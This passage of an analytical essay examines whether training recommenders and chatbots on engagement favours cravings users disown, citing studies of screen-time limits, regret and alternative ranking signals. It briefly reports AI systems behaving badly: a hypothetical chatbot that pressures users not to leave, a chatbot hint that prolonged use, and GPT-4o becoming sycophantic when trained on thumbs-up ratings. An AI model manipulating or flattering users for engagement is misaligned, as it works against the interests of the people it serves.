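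It is less certain whether people reject high-excess items more often, and the result depends heavily on whether they do. Suppose half of a large stock of equally liked videos has high excess wanting, and a user rejects the pull of 60 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. Rejected videos would make up 45 percent of a random feed and 60 percent of a feed that picked only high-excess videos. If the two rates were equal, picking by wanting would not change the share of rejected videos. If the rates were reversed, it would help the user by lowering that share from 45 to 30 percent.

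### Why cravings outlast a change of mind

*Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) gives a reason to expect that people will disown excess wanting. A craving, unlike a cognitive desire, does not fade when a person changes their mind about the outcome. It also works more like an intention than an ordinary desire, because it leads to action unless something stops it.

Many of the desires that keep moving people against their own judgment should therefore be cravings. But it doesn't follow that people reject most of their cravings, as the charge against engagement requires. Someone may be glad, for example, to feel drawn to their inbox.

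Holton and Berridge take a middle path between the view that addiction is a disease that removes control and the view that it is ordinary choice. Against the choice view, they note that people who have been through withdrawal are much more likely to take the drug again than people who never started are to take it at all. If addicts simply cared little about the future or had false beliefs about the drug, as that view holds, people who have been through withdrawal should be the least likely to take it, since they know what it does to them and no longer have withdrawal to avoid. Against the disease view, they cite airline pilots and anesthesiologists, who must pass random drug tests to keep their jobs and are remarkably good at giving up. They argue that cravings are very hard to resist, but that people can resist them with effort, which is harder under stress and fatigue.

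The account also covers gambling, shopping and the internet. But drugs act directly on the dopamine system, so a person can come to want a drug whether or not it does them any good. A feed doesn't act on that system directly, so the wanting must have started with something that was pleasant or that the brain registered as beneficial. Once established, the wanting fades very slowly, even if the person stops liking the feed. Disowned cravings may therefore be more common for an app that has got worse, or that someone has outgrown, than for one they have just discovered.

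### Whose behavior the training data contain

Self-control can hide cravings from a company's logs. As Holton and Berridge observe, a person who does nothing may have no desire to act or may be resisting a strong one. Suppose a man who is trying to give up gambling videos sees 20 thumbnails, craves 12 of the videos and opens 2. The log shows a click rate of 10 percent, as it would for someone with a mild interest.

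In the short run this protects him, because the recommender will show him fewer gambling videos. But if both clicks came after midnight, when he was tired, a model that takes the time of day into account will learn to show him gambling videos at that hour, when he is least able to resist them.

People who quit disappear from the data. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 10 messages a day, and a new version starts pressing them to stay when they say goodbye. Twenty leave in annoyance, and the other 80 send 12 messages each. Total messages fall from 1,000 to 960, but the average per remaining user rises by 20 percent. The company can count the people who left, but it will train its next reward model only on data from people who put up with the pressure. Quitting also removes some disowned cravings from the data, since the people who leave may include those who most wanted to stop.

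Heavy users supply a disproportionate share of training events. If 90 people send 10 messages a day each, and 10 people who wish to stop send 90 each, both groups send 900. The 10 heavy users supply half of the training events, so a style of reply that keeps them writing counts as much as everything the other 90 respond to. Weighting each person equally would reduce the heavy users' share to a tenth.

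Data skewed toward heavy users are easy to find. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people for a week, and one of them supplied 17 percent of the social media sessions, when an equal share would have been under 5 percent. The researchers averaged their main results person by person so that heavy users would not dominate them. But heavy use doesn't prove that someone wishes to stop. If heavy users were as content as everyone else, their extra weight in the data would not favor disowned cravings.

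What a model learns from heavy users can also affect everyone else, because it changes what people see and then click on. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Small early leads grew into large ones, and the same song could do well in one group and badly in another. A format that a few heavy users favored early could become common in a similar way, even if it isn't what most people want most.

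### How much social media use people disown

One way to measure how much use people disown is to let them limit it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, did this with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override them immediately.

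Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them in place into the final weeks. Access to limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. Someone who sets a limit the day before gives something up to act against a desire they expect to have, so this is better evidence that they disown the desire than a complaint in a survey.

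In a separate random draw, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group while the payments lasted. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the following three weeks and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that, so cutting down apparently makes it easier to use less later.

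The researchers put these results into an economic model in which a self-control problem means using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. They estimate that such problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The effect of the limits accounts for 22 of those minutes, and the other 26 come from habit. In the model, today's use increases tomorrow's demand, so a person who never overused the apps would also have a weaker habit. The habit portion is a projection that depends on assumptions about how habits fade. It isn't evidence of incentive sensitization, because past use could increase later use by making the apps more enjoyable.

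People differ widely around this average. In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants, more than an hour for 32 percent and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. By these figures, the 32 percent account for at least half of the unwanted minutes. Anyone with 100 unwanted minutes a day is also a heavy user, so the example of the ten people who send half the messages may not be far-fetched.

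However, people welcome much of their phone use. About 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better. The brief estimates that overuse costs American users a total of about $20 billion a year. Estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

Some economists doubt that taking up a commitment device reveals a self-control problem. Carrera and colleagues found that people sometimes accept one to please the researchers or because they haven't thought it through. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) reply in their working paper that their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used them more also scored higher on other measures of self-control problems. Their estimate of self-control problems was even larger when they based it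 on how much people valued the payments for cutting down. They also cite a smaller experiment by Hoong that found similar signs of substantial problems.

This experiment is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't settle how large it is. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the surveys walked them through setting limits to match their stated ideals. The researchers expect the limits would have had less effect without that help. But when they reweighted the sample to resemble American adults, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased. The experiment also took place at the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms.

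People's use of other tools suggests the same thing. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites a review of 367 tools for digital self-control and describes them as a way to commit in advance for people who don't trust their future selves. Ahmed and colleagues mention a six-week field experiment in which 280 people used an app that made them wait briefly before opening another app and let them change their minds. The app cut actual openings by 57 percent. Some of the abandoned attempts probably came from idleness rather than from cravings people disown, but the urge behind them didn't last through a short pause.

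People can also judge their own use too harshly. NDTV's *New Study Shows Most Instagram Use Is Habit, Not Addiction* reports research by Anderson and Wood in which 18 percent of Instagram users said they felt somewhat addicted and 5 percent substantially so, while only 2 percent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. The researchers then took a separate group of 824 users and asked some of them to think of their scrolling as an addiction. These users felt less in control than people who heard it called a habit, and according to Nature Asia (2025), they blamed themselves and the platform more.

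People who wrongly believe they are addicted can still be right that they want to scroll less, so the 2 percent figure does not measure how many people disown some of their use. But the experiment suggests that people sometimes disown their use because of what they have heard about social media, rather than anything they noticed about themselves.

### Which sessions people regret

Time limits on an app show that people want to use it less, but not which recommended items they would rather have avoided. Studies of regret come closer to showing that. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) took screenshots of 17 people's phones every five seconds for a week. Each evening, the participants rated how much they regretted the day's sessions. A language model sorted 34,313 screenshots from social media apps by activity.

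Participants regretted recommended posts and comment threads most, and private messages and searches least. Posts from accounts they followed fell in between. Across all kinds of phone use, they most regretted sessions they started with no particular goal. One participant said that using Facebook for a deliberate break was less regrettable than using it to avoid doing something else. When participants opened a social media app to talk to someone, they ended up doing other things more than 60 percent of the time, and regretted those sessions slightly more.

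Platforms have the most freedom to choose recommended posts through their ranking, so critics of engagement would expect this pattern. But recommended posts also tend to come from strangers, and one participant complained that they were random. People might regret them just as much if a platform picked them without using engagement.

The participants in Ahmed and colleagues' study, mostly students, rated their regret about 1,445 social media sessions right after each one ended. The average was 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little below the midpoint. Regret depended much less on how long a session lasted than on whether it lasted longer than intended. In a model that included both, the coefficient was 0.72 for the gap between intended and actual time and 0.18 for duration. However, people reported their intentions after the session, so someone who regretted it may have misremembered how long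 they had meant to stay.

About 80 percent of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person. Regret was also higher at night, even after adjusting for session length. A person might therefore welcome a video at lunch but not at one in the morning. The table at the start of this section is too simple, because people's approval of an item's pull can change from one session to the next.

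Neither study measured how much people liked what they saw. The regretted sessions may just have been duller, in which case they aren't evidence about equally liked items. The Twitter audit has the same gap, since it compared what people said they wanted to see without matching the tweets for enjoyment. Research on everyday desires doesn't fill this gap either. In one study Ahmed and colleagues cite, 205 adults reported 7,827 desires as they arose. Desires for media conflicted with other goals more often than most other desires did, and people were worse at resisting them. But a desire can conflict with a goal without the person disowning it, as when someone is torn between two good films.

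### Whether reflection should overrule craving

Calling a craving a problem because the person rejects it puts their reflective judgment above the craving. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate system's preferences are the user's actual preferences, and they treat the impulsive system as an obstacle to them. Holton and Berridge's account gives a reason for this assumption. If a craving persists whatever a person learns about the thing they crave, its strength is poor evidence of what the thing is worth.

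Holton and Berridge also argue that a drug corrupts the process that normally attaches desires to beneficial things, which makes a craving for the drug irrational in itself. They say this does not apply to behavioral addictions, in which people may act against their better judgment but the process that formed the desire worked normally. So nobody can dismiss a craving for a feed as a malfunction, as Holton and Berridge do with cocaine.

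Some psychologists doubt that there are two sides to choose between. Ahmed and colleagues favor a theory in which the brain makes a single estimate of each option's value at the moment of choice, weighing the reward, the effort and what the person would be giving up. On this theory, the midnight scroller keeps scrolling because the video is more vivid than the next morning's tiredness, and regrets it later, when the tiredness is vivid too. Reflection would still deserve some authority because it takes more into account, but it would not belong to a truer self.

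People's stated preferences don't always take more into account than their choices in the moment. Someone planning their evening at noon may intend to watch documentaries and forget how tired they will be by nine. People also like to think well of themselves, and it is easy to tell a researcher that they would rather be reading. The experiment with limits is less open to this objection, because participants who set a limit to look good lost access to Instagram the next day. They could have raised the limit for the day after, but most participants kept theirs for months.

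Still, the results give reason to doubt that the hours people disowned were as bad as they thought. Being paid to cut down improved participants' overall wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The payments lasted only three weeks, and larger benefits might take longer to appear, but people may also have been giving up something they enjoyed.

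The criticism of engagement signals still applies when people enjoy what they disown, but acting on their wish to avoid it can then deprive them of some pleasure. Their rejection therefore deserves more weight when it lasts and when they will give something up to act on it, so a limit that someone keeps for 12 weeks counts for much more than a moment of embarrassment about a celebrity video.

### Whether users would leave

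A company that caters to cravings its users reject risks losing those users. This risk protects users only if they can predict roughly how much they will use a service, and it seems that they can. In the experiment with limits, the control group underestimated its future use by only about 4 percent.

But people who want less of a service often want to keep the rest. The researchers estimated that 69 percent of use had nothing to do with self-control problems, and someone who deleted the apps would lose that use too. A company can therefore cause a fair amount of unwanted use and still keep people who value the service. Limits let participants cut the unwanted use and keep the rest, which may be why so many used them. The 2026 brief also cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues on users who would prefer a platform not to exist but stay because they would miss out if only they left.

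Training can also account for the risk of losing users. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* presents its simulator mainly as a way to reduce addiction, but notes that companies could use the same mechanisms for growth. It identifies similar content as a main cause of fatigue, so a company could space out similar videos to keep people coming back without tiring them. Jessie's hint at one more thing to say, which kept people longest, did not make them more inclined to give up the app. The risk of losing users therefore limits how far a company can push engagement, but still leaves it some room to do so.

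### A tendency that depends on the content

Engagement signals may tend to favor cravings that people disown, but only under some conditions. The signals can favor a language lesson as readily as a quarrel, many people are content with their use, and the same person regrets some sessions and not others. The tendency is most plausible for recommended videos and comment threads, particularly late at night or when someone has opened an app for no reason, and least plausible for messages and searches, which people seldom regret. There is much less evidence about chatbots, because none of the studies of limits or regret covered them.

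Allcott and colleagues similarly distinguish addictive features from those that are simply engaging. Both lengthen sessions, but people choosing in advance would prefer not to have an addictive feature, while an engaging one makes them want to allow themselves more time. The researchers call for more work on telling the two apart, partly because of lawsuits. In one, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026 and awarded $6 million.

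To test this directly, researchers could ask people to rate the same items for enjoyment and for whether they were glad to be drawn to them. The researchers would then compare a recommender trained on engagement with one that picks at random, looking only at items people enjoyed equally. If the engagement-trained recommender showed more items that people were not glad to be drawn to, that would mean engagement signals favor cravings people disown, at least for that content. The size of the difference would show how much this mattered.

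## Which other signals could stand in for engagement

A company that wants to stop favoring cravings that people disown needs to train on a signal other than engagement. Enough people have to provide that signal to train a model, and it has to differ between desires they endorse and desires they don't. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what seven platforms had learned about such signals, drawing on the workshop of 18 experts mentioned earlier.

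Their review also explains why companies add other signals to engagement but rarely stop using engagement itself. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months.

### Asking about one item at a time

Five of the seven platforms already asked users about single items and used the answers in ranking. What an answer measures depends on the question. Take the man who is trying to give up gambling videos, and suppose that he enjoys them. He could honestly answer five common questions like this:

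| Question about a gambling video | His answer | What it is closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Are you satisfied with this video? | Yes | Liking |
| Does it match your interests? | A great deal | Wanting or liking |
| How likely are you to come back for more like it? | Very likely | Wanting |
| Was it worth your time? | Barely | Endorsement |
| Do you want to see more like it? | No | Endorsement |

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared the three middle questions on one of Meta's platforms, with at least 58,000 answers to each. Average answers to the question about coming back correlated at 0.63 with those about "worth your time" and 0.58 with those about interests, so the gambler's mixed answers are probably unusual. The researchers preferred the question about coming back because it best predicted whether people returned the next day. But it is a poor substitute for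 engagement because it asks people to predict their own behavior, and someone with a strong craving can correctly predict that they will give in.

Most users never see a survey, so companies train a model to predict what they would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such model. Each day, randomly chosen viewers rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale of 1 to 5. Engineers convert the ratings to yes-or-no answers and train a small model to predict them, largely from the main ranking model's predictions of likes, shares and other reactions. The ranking system then modestly boosts videos with high predicted answers and demotes those with low ones.

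According to the survey, only 48.3 percent of the videos that Meta's earlier rule of thumb identified as matching a user's interests matched them. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.8 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. But the gambler would have rated his videos highly, so this model would keep recommending them.

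Predicted answers are also a weak guide to real ones. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2. If answers follow a bell curve and a model picks the video it ranks first out of a hundred, that video would score about 2.5 standard deviations above average with perfect predictions, but only 0.5 with a correlation of 0.2.

### Asking later

Some platforms ask about the last session when the user next opens the app. By then any craving has probably passed and the user has felt any ill effects, such as a bad night's sleep. A delayed answer is therefore more likely than an immediate one to reflect what the person endorses. It can also correct a misleading first impression, like the early lead of the friendly chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

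A weekly rating is hard to trace to its cause. Someone who sees 200 posts a day has seen 1,400 by the end of the week, and a single rating can't show which of them spoiled the week. A chatbot should be easier to judge this way, since one program wrote every reply.

Companies can avoid the problem by using delayed answers to compare whole rankings, as two platforms at the workshop did. But Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A test needs answers from about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. If 2 percent of users respond, the company has to survey about 314,000 people per group.

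*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that shows why it is useful to ask people about their experiences later. For up to six months, 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X saw either their normal feeds or one of five rankings designed mainly to reduce political hostility. Surveys asked about their experiences over the previous two weeks. The new rankings increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day, but people's reported experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. A company that looked only at time on X would have counted the change as a success. But time fell on Facebook and Reddit, so the trial can't show that the people who spent longer on X were the ones who had a worse experience.

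### Waiting to see who comes back

Retention has a similar advantage, because someone who is still using an app months later has had time to reconsider. A longer test can reverse the result of a short one. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

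Training directly on retention is hard because return visits are infrequent, come late and depend on many recommendations at once. Pinterest, where people browse and save images, looked for an earlier signal to use instead. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the site at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4 percent then used it at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change, but skimming many topics did not once the researchers accounted for how much each person had seen.

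Pinterest's models now credit an image for what the user does afterwards. Each save, download or screenshot adds to the image's score, but adds less with every step that passes. If the discount factor is 0.9, a save at the first step adds 1 and another at the third adds 0.81, for a total of 1.81. In a test that rewarded downloads and screenshots, the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36 percent, and the number of weekly users rose by about 0.1 percent.

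The company also penalized images that people opened and left within a second. Overall results improved at first, but less active users began to return less often, a problem that engineers looking only at the average would have missed. Shortening the cutoff to half a second for those users fixed it.

Wang and colleagues justify these substitutes by reasoning that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to quicker returns. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes returned about 2.2 hours sooner than the rest, but keen users would have long sessions and quick returns anyway. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session can also be long because the user can't stop. A company trying to improve retention can therefore end up rewarding session length again.

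Even perfect data on returns would not solve the main problem, because someone who comes back every night to a feed they wish they had quit would still count as a success under a retention metric.

### Teaching an algorithm by holding back

Users can try to correct a feed by ignoring what they don't want more of. In Shirali's model, one kind of content holds attention longer and another is more rewarding. The algorithm maximizes engagement, so a user who prefers the rewarding kind has to ignore the kind that holds attention longer, and loses whatever value it would have had.

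When most other users favor the tempting content, holding back pays only for someone who looks far enough ahead:

horizon > R / (R − T)

The horizon is roughly how many future recommendations the user takes into account. R is the value of a rewarding item, and T is the value of a tempting one. If R is 10 and T is 5, holding back is worthwhile only if the user looks more than 2 recommendations ahead. The threshold rises to 5 if T is 8 and to 10 if T is 9, so holding back is hardest to justify when the tempting content is almost as good as the rewarding content. Users who don't look far enough ahead accept the tempting content, and the algorithm keeps supplying it.

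A button for showing disinterest lowers the threshold, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. The user can then send a clear signal without giving up all of the tempting content. If that content holds attention L times as long and pressing the button costs c, the condition becomes:

horizon > (R − T/L + c) / (R − T)

With R at 10, T at 8, L at 2 and c at 1, the threshold drops from 5 to 3.5.

Shirali derived these results from a model and did not test them on people. The model also assumes that the deliberate system controls whether a person engages, while the impulsive one controls only for how long. But someone with a strong craving may find it hardest to avoid starting. If so, using self-restraint as the signal would work worst for the people who most need it.

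### Buttons, settings and limits

An instruction such as "show me less of this" is closer to endorsement than a click is, because the user is saying what the feed should contain. But few people give such instructions. On most platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' review, at most a few percent of users did anything to adjust their ranking besides following accounts. Facebook found that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

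The few instructions that users give companies about what to show them are informative. Facebook trained a model to predict when users would dismiss a post, for instance by clicking the X in its corner, and used the predictions in ranking. Scores on its "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3 percent. But some people report or block posts to harm a rival, so companies have to limit how much any one person's instructions count.

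Leaving a setting alone is weak evidence of endorsing it, because defaults also affect which setting people end up with. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72 percent of people hid their like counts when they had to choose to, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure cleanly measures what people prefer.

Some newer tools offer user control as their main feature. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky that gives users more say over how it ranks posts. More than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. These users had gone looking for a different feed, so other people may be less enthusiastic about it.

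A much larger share of people used time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, although the researchers had helped them set the limits up. Because a limit doesn't single out particular items, it works better as a cap on total recommendations than as a score for each one.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Even if only a few people press a button, a company can use those presses to interpret everyone's behavior. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) developed a way to do this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* and applied it to notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users.

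"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" treats whether a user values a Twitter notification as a hidden fact that is either true or false. It uses the "See less often" button as an anchor, a behavior that reveals the hidden fact almost for certain, on the assumption that nobody presses it on a notification they value. The paper then diagrams which behaviors depend on which, since a user has to open a tweet before replying to it, for example. Finally, it calculates how likely it is that a user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it.

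This invented example has 1,000 notifications. It uses Milli and colleagues' assumption that users value half of the notifications the algorithm picks and none of those sent at random.

| What the user did | Notifications | Also pressed "See less often" |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 300 | 40 |
| Clicked and watched a video | 100 | 10 |
| Clicked and replied | 100 | 4 |

1. Suppose users click on 20 percent of the random notifications. These have no value, so users should also click on about 20 percent of the 500 unvalued notifications in the sample, which is 100. The other 200 clicks were on valued ones, so a click means a 67 percent chance of value.
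2. All 40 presses after a click must have come from those 100 unvalued notifications. Users therefore press the button on 40 percent of the unvalued notifications they click on.
3. The 4 presses among the replies then imply 10 unvalued notifications (4 divided by 0.4), so a reply means a 90 percent chance of value.
4. The 10 presses among the videos imply 25 unvalued notifications, so watching means a 75 percent chance.

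The last two steps assume that replying or watching doesn't itself change how likely someone is to press the button on a notification they don't value.

The diagram matters because people often click to find out what a tweet is before rejecting it. Suppose there were 50 presses in total and the calculation ignored this habit. It would assume that users press the button on 10 percent of all unvalued notifications, clicked or not. The 40 presses after a click would then imply 400 unvalued notifications out of 300, which is impossible. The simplest version of the Twitter model failed in just this way and produced negative probabilities for most behaviors. The full version gave these results:

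| Behavior on Twitter | Estimated chance that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Stayed more than 6 seconds | 80% |
| Followed a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The ordering looks sensible, and a company can recalculate it as habits change instead of guessing how much each behavior should count. But the high figure for replies is a reason for caution. Epstein and colleagues found that on X in 2024, people's replies, unlike their likes, did not favor posts that matched their values. When someone answers an infuriating tweet without pressing "See less often", this method treats the reply as evidence that replies are valuable. Viewing time also looks more valuable when someone spends a minute on a tweet and regrets it but doesn't press the button.

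The method therefore depends on whether people use the anchor when they reject one of their own desires. Milli and colleagues caution against using Twitter's "favorite" button as an anchor, because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They checked whether their estimates made sense but did not report whether ranking by those estimates left users better off. The same calculation would work with a better anchor, such as a survey answer about whether the person was glad to have seen the item.

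### A less toxic feed that people enjoyed

A company can also change a feed without relying on each reader's reactions. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment with 2,000 politically affiliated American Bluesky users. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, the researchers randomly gave each person one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed the newest posts first, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

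After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57 percent more political posts than people with the chronological one. The third feed contained less toxicity and moral outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. In this case at least, the posts that attracted the most engagement did not make the platform more enjoyable.

The two descriptions of the experiment disagree about how the third feed worked. Northwestern says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, says it only gave less weight to the loudest accounts, regardless of what they posted. The difference matters to a company that wants to copy the result without judging its users' posts. The study was also run on Bluesky, whose users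 lean left, and hardly anyone in it engaged with the toxic posts, so the participants may not have craved them.

In Stray and colleagues' larger trial, people's experiences got slightly worse, but most of that decline came from two rankings, one that added news and one that replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones caused no significant decline. Together, the trials suggest that people don't much miss toxic posts but may mind when researchers choose the replacements.

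### Why enjoyment is not enough

If a company could measure liking perfectly and trained a system on nothing else, joyless scrolling would become rare. But the system would still give people more of the harmful things they enjoy, such as cigarettes for a smoker who savors them. A chatbot trained on how much people enjoyed each reply would also learn to flatter, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI gave thumbs-up ratings a larger role in its training.

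Measuring endorsement requires a question or an instruction that invites people to judge the desire itself, such as "was this worth your time?", a request to see less of something, or a limit they set in advance. People may give the answer that makes them look good, and "worth your time" is such a low standard that answers tend to cluster at the top of the scale. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues found that ranking by what people said they wanted could strengthen echo chambers.

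People might also not open a feed built only on endorsement, just as the four-hour film went back to the rental company unwatched. It seems better to use endorsement to decide which desires a feed should serve, and liking to choose among the items that serve them. For example, someone who wants to learn woodworking should get an entertaining woodworking video rather than a dull one.

### Who pays and who decides

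Meta's survey model raised engagement and Pinterest's rewards raised retention, but companies tend to adopt signals that cost them little revenue. Pinterest, for example, chooses its weights to keep immediate engagement steady while retention improves. A signal that cut unwanted use by an hour a day would fail such a test even if users were delighted with it. The published successes therefore show that companies can improve on engagement as a signal, but they are little evidence of what happens when a company's revenue conflicts with its users' wishes.

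Someone also has to choose the question, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous one that justifies demoting the posts it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Stray and colleagues chose a goal their participants had not asked for, and slightly reduced political hostility but made people's experience slightly worse. That may well be a good trade for a country, but it is a different aim from giving people the feed they would choose for themselves.
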